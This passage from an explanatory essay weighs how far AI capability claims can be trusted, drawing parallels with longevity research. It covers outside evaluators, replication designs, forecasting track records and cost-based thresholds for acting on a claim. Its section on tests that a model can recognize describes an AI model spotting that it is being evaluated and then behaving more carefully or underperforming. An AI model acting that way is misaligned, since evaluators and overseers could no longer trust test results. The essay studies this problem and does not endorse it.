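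Epoch AI's test was a fair test of what customers could buy, but it was not a failed replication of the December result, because the model and conditions were different. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run that used less computing. But most people remembered the 25 percent score, which nobody outside OpenAI could ever repeat.

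These scores are old by AI standards, and current models are far better at mathematics. But an AI counterpart to the mouse program would need several evaluators with a common protocol, tasks the developer has never seen, access to the exact model behind the claim, a commitment to publish unwelcome results, and funding that doesn't come from the developer. The episode shows the need for most of these.

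### The evaluators AI has now

Several outside organizations already test AI models, though none meets every condition. They include the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI, the company Artificial Analysis, and government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Evaluator | Money | Tasks | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
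| METR | Donations; takes no payment from developers for evaluations, but has accepted free model access | Many are private | Released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Detailed reports, sometimes with material removed at a developer's request |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work, including OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath | Public and private | Mostly released models | Scores for many models, good and bad |
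| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and custom testing, with AI companies among the customers | Mostly public benchmarks | Mostly released models | One ranking for all models |
| Government institutes | Taxes | Many are secret, especially on security | Some unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Selective |

Artificial Analysis comes closest to a common protocol because it runs the same tests on every model. Its founders told the podcast *Latent Space* that they also open accounts under other names, so that a company can't give them a better model than it gives its customers. This solves the problem of access, but only for models on sale. METR has more independent funding and often sees more of a company's internal work, but it depends on the company's cooperation, as the redactions in its report on Anthropic show. Government institutes have independent funding and sometimes early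 access, but they concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks. They are unlikely to check whether a model is as good at accounting as its developer says.

A bigger gap is that these four groups rarely test the same claim together, as the sites of a single program would. Each uses its own tasks and methods, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell why.

A small joint program, proposed here and based on the mouse program, could be fairly simple. If a developer claimed that its model can handle routine bookkeeping, three evaluators would agree on a definition of the job, and each would write 150 tasks and keep them secret from the developer. Varied tasks would make the result less likely to depend on one kind of case, as genetically varied mice do in drug tests. If the model succeeded on about 70 percent of the tasks, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points for each evaluator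 and 2.2 for the three combined.

Each evaluator would then run the other two evaluators' tasks with its own software. If one evaluator got low scores on everyone's tasks, its software would be the likely cause. If all three got low scores on one evaluator's tasks, those tasks would probably be harder. The developer could submit its preferred harness, so that nobody could blame a poor result on weak elicitation. The developer would have to keep the exact model available until the tests were finished, and the evaluators would publish the combined result whatever it was.

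All large developers could pay into a fund for replications, and a separate board could decide which claims to test. A replication would probably take weeks, compared with about four years to test a drug in mice, so an evaluator could repeat it for each major release.

### Auditors and the European Commission

Outsiders are gaining more power over AI developers. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments grew out of a voluntary agreement with the White House.

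Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it, either to investigate serious risks or to check whether a company is obeying the law when the company's documents are not enough to tell.

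Neither arrangement requires anyone to replicate a capability claim. The American commitments, as Reuters describes them, concern safety teams and internal controls, and an auditor could approve a company's controls without rerunning any benchmarks. The Commission can repeat a developer's tests but is not required to, and it would do so to check legal compliance or risk, not to correct an inflated programming score. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes a little closer because it calls for evaluations of serious risks to be reproducible, but it does not ensure that anyone reproduces them.

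Both could easily be extended. An auditor already inside a company could pick at random a few figures from each release announcement and ask for a rerun with the same model, tasks and settings. This would catch selective reporting and simple mistakes, but not a flawed benchmark.

### A contest for aging clocks

AI researchers could learn from longevity science about replication, but longevity researchers could also learn from machine learning, which has long relied on hidden test sets. An organizer publishes some data for training, keeps the answers to the rest secret, and scores everyone's predictions the same way. Entrants can't adjust their formulas to fit the hidden answers or choose a test that suits them.

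The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, the group behind Moqri and colleagues' review, applied this method to aging clocks in an open challenge that began in 2024. Entrants received methylation data and had to predict the donors' calendar ages, which the organizers kept hidden. In further rounds, the task was to predict death and disease. This is clearly better than letting each research team test its own clock on data it chose, because every clock is tested on the same people and scored by the same rule.

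The contest can show which clock predicts best, but not whether lowering the clock's reading lengthens life. Testing that would take a trial-level test, which clocks have never had. To run one as a competition, the organizers would have to hide the results of treatments. They could collect stored blood from finished randomized trials, give entrants the methylation data from before and after treatment, and ask which group in each trial went on to live longer.

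Such a contest would have to guard against luck. If it covered 20 trials, someone guessing at random would have about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. But if 100 entrants were all guessing, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of them did that well. The organizers would need to keep another 20 trials in reserve and test the winning clock on those, where a winner who had only been lucky would again have about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. Few finished trials have kept suitable blood samples and also recorded enough deaths, so finding 40 of them may be harder than attracting entrants.

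## Where the comparison breaks down

The argument from analogy is that slow outcomes lead people to rely on proxy measures, so AI claims may go wrong as longevity claims did. AI differs from aging research at nearly every step of this argument. Some differences make AI claims more believable, while others make them harder to check.

### Outcomes that arrive within days

The first premise, that the most important outcome is slow or expensive to observe, is much less true of AI. The proposed metformin trial would have needed 3,000 people for five years. A company can learn within weeks whether an agent solves more of its customers' problems, and a weather service learns within days whether a hurricane forecast was right. So AI developers have less excuse for weak evidence than longevity researchers do, and they can correct a mistaken claim much sooner.

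Speed helps even with rare failures. If a system succeeds in n runs out of n, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour and 1,000 run at the same time, the test takes 30 hours. But the test is only this fast if a computer can recognize a failure. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking each run, the checking alone takes 5,000 hours.

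Some AI outcomes also take years to observe, such as whether children who learn from an AI tutor do better later in school, or whether programs written by agents are still easy to maintain after many rounds of changes. For these outcomes, the first premise holds nearly as well as it does for aging.

Developers publish many benchmark scores and few measurements of real use, even for outcomes that appear quickly, where delay can't be the reason. A likelier explanation is that studies of real use cost money, hold up a release and may produce disappointing results. If this inference is right, the comparison with aging research depends less on delay and more on the third premise, that good news brings rewards.

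### A better track record

Nobody has shown that any drug lengthens the lives of healthy people by slowing aging. AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures and hurricane forecasts that beat the official ones. This matters because a field's track record affects how much a new piece of evidence should convince anyone. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

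where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take evidence with a strength of 5. In a field where 1 claim in 20 has held up, it raises the probability of a new claim from 5 percent to 21 percent. In a field where half have held up, the same evidence raises it from 50 percent to 83 percent.

However, the result depends on which claims go into the record. A proof or a hurricane forecast can be checked directly, so neither needs a stand-in measure. Both show that AI has real abilities, but they can't show that benchmark scores predict useful work. Developers can train a model more easily on tasks a computer can grade, so success at proofs may not extend to managing a project. Someone judging a claim about office work should start from the record of similar claims. That record includes Epoch AI's test on its own work, in which none of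 six leading models met the standard for an employee.

The track record also raises doubt about the fourth premise, that stand-ins and incentives caused longevity science's credibility problems. Many treatments may have disappointed because aging is hard to slow. If so, AI developers could have the same incentives and still be right more often. But a claim that turns out to be true can go beyond the evidence that was offered for it.

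### When the model disappears first

Researchers could test resveratrol again years after the first mouse result because it was still the same molecule. An AI model may be off the market within months, and some announced versions never go on sale. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, warns that using AI to develop AI could make progress too fast for evaluators to measure. The introduction to *Mind the Gaps*, a December podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a widening gap between the strongest models inside the laboratories and those the public can use. Outsiders may therefore be able to repeat a test only on a weaker model than the one behind the claim.

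One way around this is to replicate a trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In August 2025 Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's historical doubling time at about 210 days, but at only about 135 days for that year. With a doubling time of d days, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of

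2^(365 ÷ d)

which is 3.3 for 210 days and 6.5 for 135. An agent that could handle two-hour tasks would have a successor a year later that could handle tasks of either 6.7 or 13 hours. Evaluators could tell which trend was right by testing the new model, even if the old ones were gone. (They would need enough long tasks, which METR's current set lacks.)

A method can also remain useful after a model is retired. If a developer claims that letting a model keep its earlier reasoning improves its scores, anyone can test this on whatever models are on sale. Regulators take a similar approach to flu vaccines, whose strains change most years. They don't require a new trial of whether each update prevents illness, because the manufacturing method already has a track record.

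Scores can keep rising on schedule, though, only because each new model was trained on more of the test questions. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring the trend again with new tasks. A trend also describes models in general, so a hospital choosing a particular model still needs tests of that model, preferably done by an outside party and before the model is replaced.

### Scores that are too low

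Most of the faults in longevity research make treatments look better than they are. AI tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because the score depends on how the model is prompted and set up. Changing two settings nearly tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3. A genuine pass shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still pass with a different setup.

This is a bigger problem when many people will use the model after the test. Say that each person who works with a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a setup that draws out some hidden ability, and that they search independently. The chance that a team of ten testers finds one is

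1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

while the chance that at least one of 1,000 users finds one is over 99.99 percent. The testers would probably report that the model lacks the ability, and the users would soon prove them wrong.

Aging research has a similar problem. In the mouse program, for example, the animals received about a third of the planned dose of dimethyl fumarate. But a laboratory can measure the dose and repeat the experiment, while nobody can list every setup that might improve a model's score.

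If a developer can blame every low score on weak elicitation, no test can count against its claim. Trying 50 setups and publishing the best score inflates the result, because part of that score will be luck. Evaluators can avoid both problems by fixing an elicitation budget in advance, choosing the setup on practice tasks, and then scoring the model on new ones.

Whether a score is too high or too low therefore depends partly on who runs the test and why. A developer preparing a release has a strong incentive to draw out its model's full abilities, so the possibility that its tests missed some of them is a poor defense of its claims. An outside evaluator with a week and a small budget is more likely to underestimate the model, as is anyone who would prefer to find no dangerous abilities.

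### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that their predictions for the next six months would have worked well as predictions for the next six to 18 months. This is evidence against a simple version of the third premise, because the people with the most to gain from hype were not far off.

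In one especially large miss, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The errors haven't always gone this way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey of AI experts and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Some well-known forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the group's members, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

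The group's forecasts moved later and then abruptly earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's past medians (the dates by which Kokotajlo thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached), and another copy of the post gives Eli Lifland's. The table adds the group's three updates from 2026: the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

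| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence by 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | The same by about 2030 (Kokotajlo) or 2035 (Lifland) |
| Early 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers by mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than before, and somewhat more confidence in them |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

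The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The main cause of the AI Futures Project's revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speedup from AI alone of 1.7 times, which is close to what one gets by taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

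2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. So the group had become more confident shortly before getting evidence that it had considered very unlikely.

Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share some of their evidence, much as aging clocks share DNA sites. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. Linch (2026) notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR's attribution of the speedup to AI relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their post quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that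 any would change the main conclusions.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises two further objections. One is that Anthropic probably also had more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of the speedup. If AI accounted for 40 percent of it instead of 80, the speedup from AI would be 2^0.4, or about 1.3. The other is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show that the resulting systems would surpass experts in everything else. The systems might need data from other fields that is slow to collect.

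Tadepalli's second objection is the familiar problem that results in one setting may not carry over to another. It applies more to the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything than to that of an AI researcher. The best reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could work on that obstacle too, but nobody has tested this because no such system exists yet. Still, the revision was based on measurements from inside a company, which are a better reason to change one's mind than an impressive demonstration.

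### Ability and effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's abilities do not translate directly into real-world effects. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting them adopted. They expect adoption to take decades because it can go only as fast as people, organizations and laws change. They cite the example of electric motors, from which factories gained little until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them.

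If this is right, a forecast can underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve while overestimating how quickly their effects will follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the related point that forecasters can expect the same benchmark gains but disagree about when AI will match people at most work, because they disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards it. The surrogate problem therefore applies to forecasts too, since evidence that people underestimated scores doesn't show that they underestimated what AI would do for the economy.

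Some recent evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, programmers wrote 30 percent more code but finished little additional work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Even METR's estimate of faster progress depends partly on benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) explains that the doubling refers to Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

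But slow adoption is a weaker argument in two cases. AI companies use their own models to build the next ones without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganize. A single user can also do harm with a dangerous ability, even if few others adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore a more convincing reason to doubt predictions of rapid change across the whole economy than to expect slow progress inside AI laboratories.

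### Tests that a model can recognize

Mice don't know they are in an experiment, but people do, which is one reason drug trials use placebos. An AI model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. It might take more care than in ordinary use, or do less well than it could. A good result would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and a poor one weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

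A placebo can't keep a model from behaving differently when it recognizes a test, because a placebo makes the treated and untreated groups equally aware of the trial but doesn't remove that awareness. Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary use and, with users' permission, compare the results with records of real use, though the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. This concern is greater for claims about how a model behaves than for claims that it can solve some problem, because recognizing a test doesn't by itself give the model a correct solution.

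### What a mistake costs

The main lesson from longevity science is not to believe claims too readily, but for some AI claims, doubting too much is the worse mistake. How sure someone should be before acting on a claim depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C₁ the cost of acting on it if it is false, and C₂ the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and ignoring the claim is a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are

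acting: (1 − p) × C₁

ignoring: p × C₂

Acting is better when (1 − p) × C₁ is less than p × C₂. Adding p × C₁ to both sides gives C₁ < p × (C₁ + C₂), so one should act when

p > C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

How sure someone should be before acting on a claim depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose giving many healthy people a useless and possibly harmful aging drug is nine times as bad as delaying one that works. A company should then be at least 90 percent sure its drug works before selling it. For a government deciding whether to prepare for an AI system that can find serious weaknesses in hospital computers, the greater danger may be waiting too long. If being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, a 10 percent chance that the system has this ability is enough to justify preparing.

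With a probability of 40 percent in both cases, the rule gives opposite advice.

| Decision | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of ignoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the treatment | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Wait |
| Prepare for the dangerous ability | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | Prepare |

The rule changes only the threshold for action, not how anyone should weigh the evidence. That is the reply to the obvious objection that anyone could demand action on thin evidence by calling a claim dangerous. A contaminated benchmark or a 30-question test is just as weak when the ability is frightening as when it is profitable, and p should be the same for everyone who has the same evidence and started from the same odds. A government that prepares when p is 40 percent should also say that the claim is probably false, and the developer can't cite the preparations as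 proof that its model is powerful.

The bar also depends on the action. Improving hospital security takes little and is useful even if the feared model never appears. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown followed by an international agreement, which would require giving up much more. If a pause would cause a loss of 6 when the forecast is wrong and prevent a loss of 9 when it is right, the bar is 6 ÷ 15, or 40 percent. Their range of 35 to 65 percent for AI that surpasses experts before 2028 falls on both sides of that bar. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on who is right about the forecast, whereas every figure in the range is well above the 10 percent bar for hospital security.

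C₂ should include only the loss that the action would prevent. Otherwise, someone could push the bar almost to zero by imagining an enormous loss. If a disaster would cause a loss of 900 and a precaution would reduce that loss by 1 percent, C₂ is 9. The estimate of what a precaution would prevent needs evidence, as does the claim about the ability.

An Anthropic policy sets its threshold in advance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions. Progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the company must be able to plausibly attribute this to AI. "Plausibly" is a low standard of proof, suitable for a precaution but not for a sales claim. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold,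 though the company had written only that it might do so imminently.

In both medicine and AI, the evidence a claim needs depends on what someone will do with it, so the different consequences of error don't neatly separate the two fields. Doctors stop prescribing a drug on a reasonable suspicion of serious harm, long before anyone has proved it, while a company needs strong evidence that an AI agent is reliable before handing over its accounts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the new forecasts. It puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, warns that some people are overreacting, and recommends plans that would work if one arrived that soon and would not fail if it took longer.
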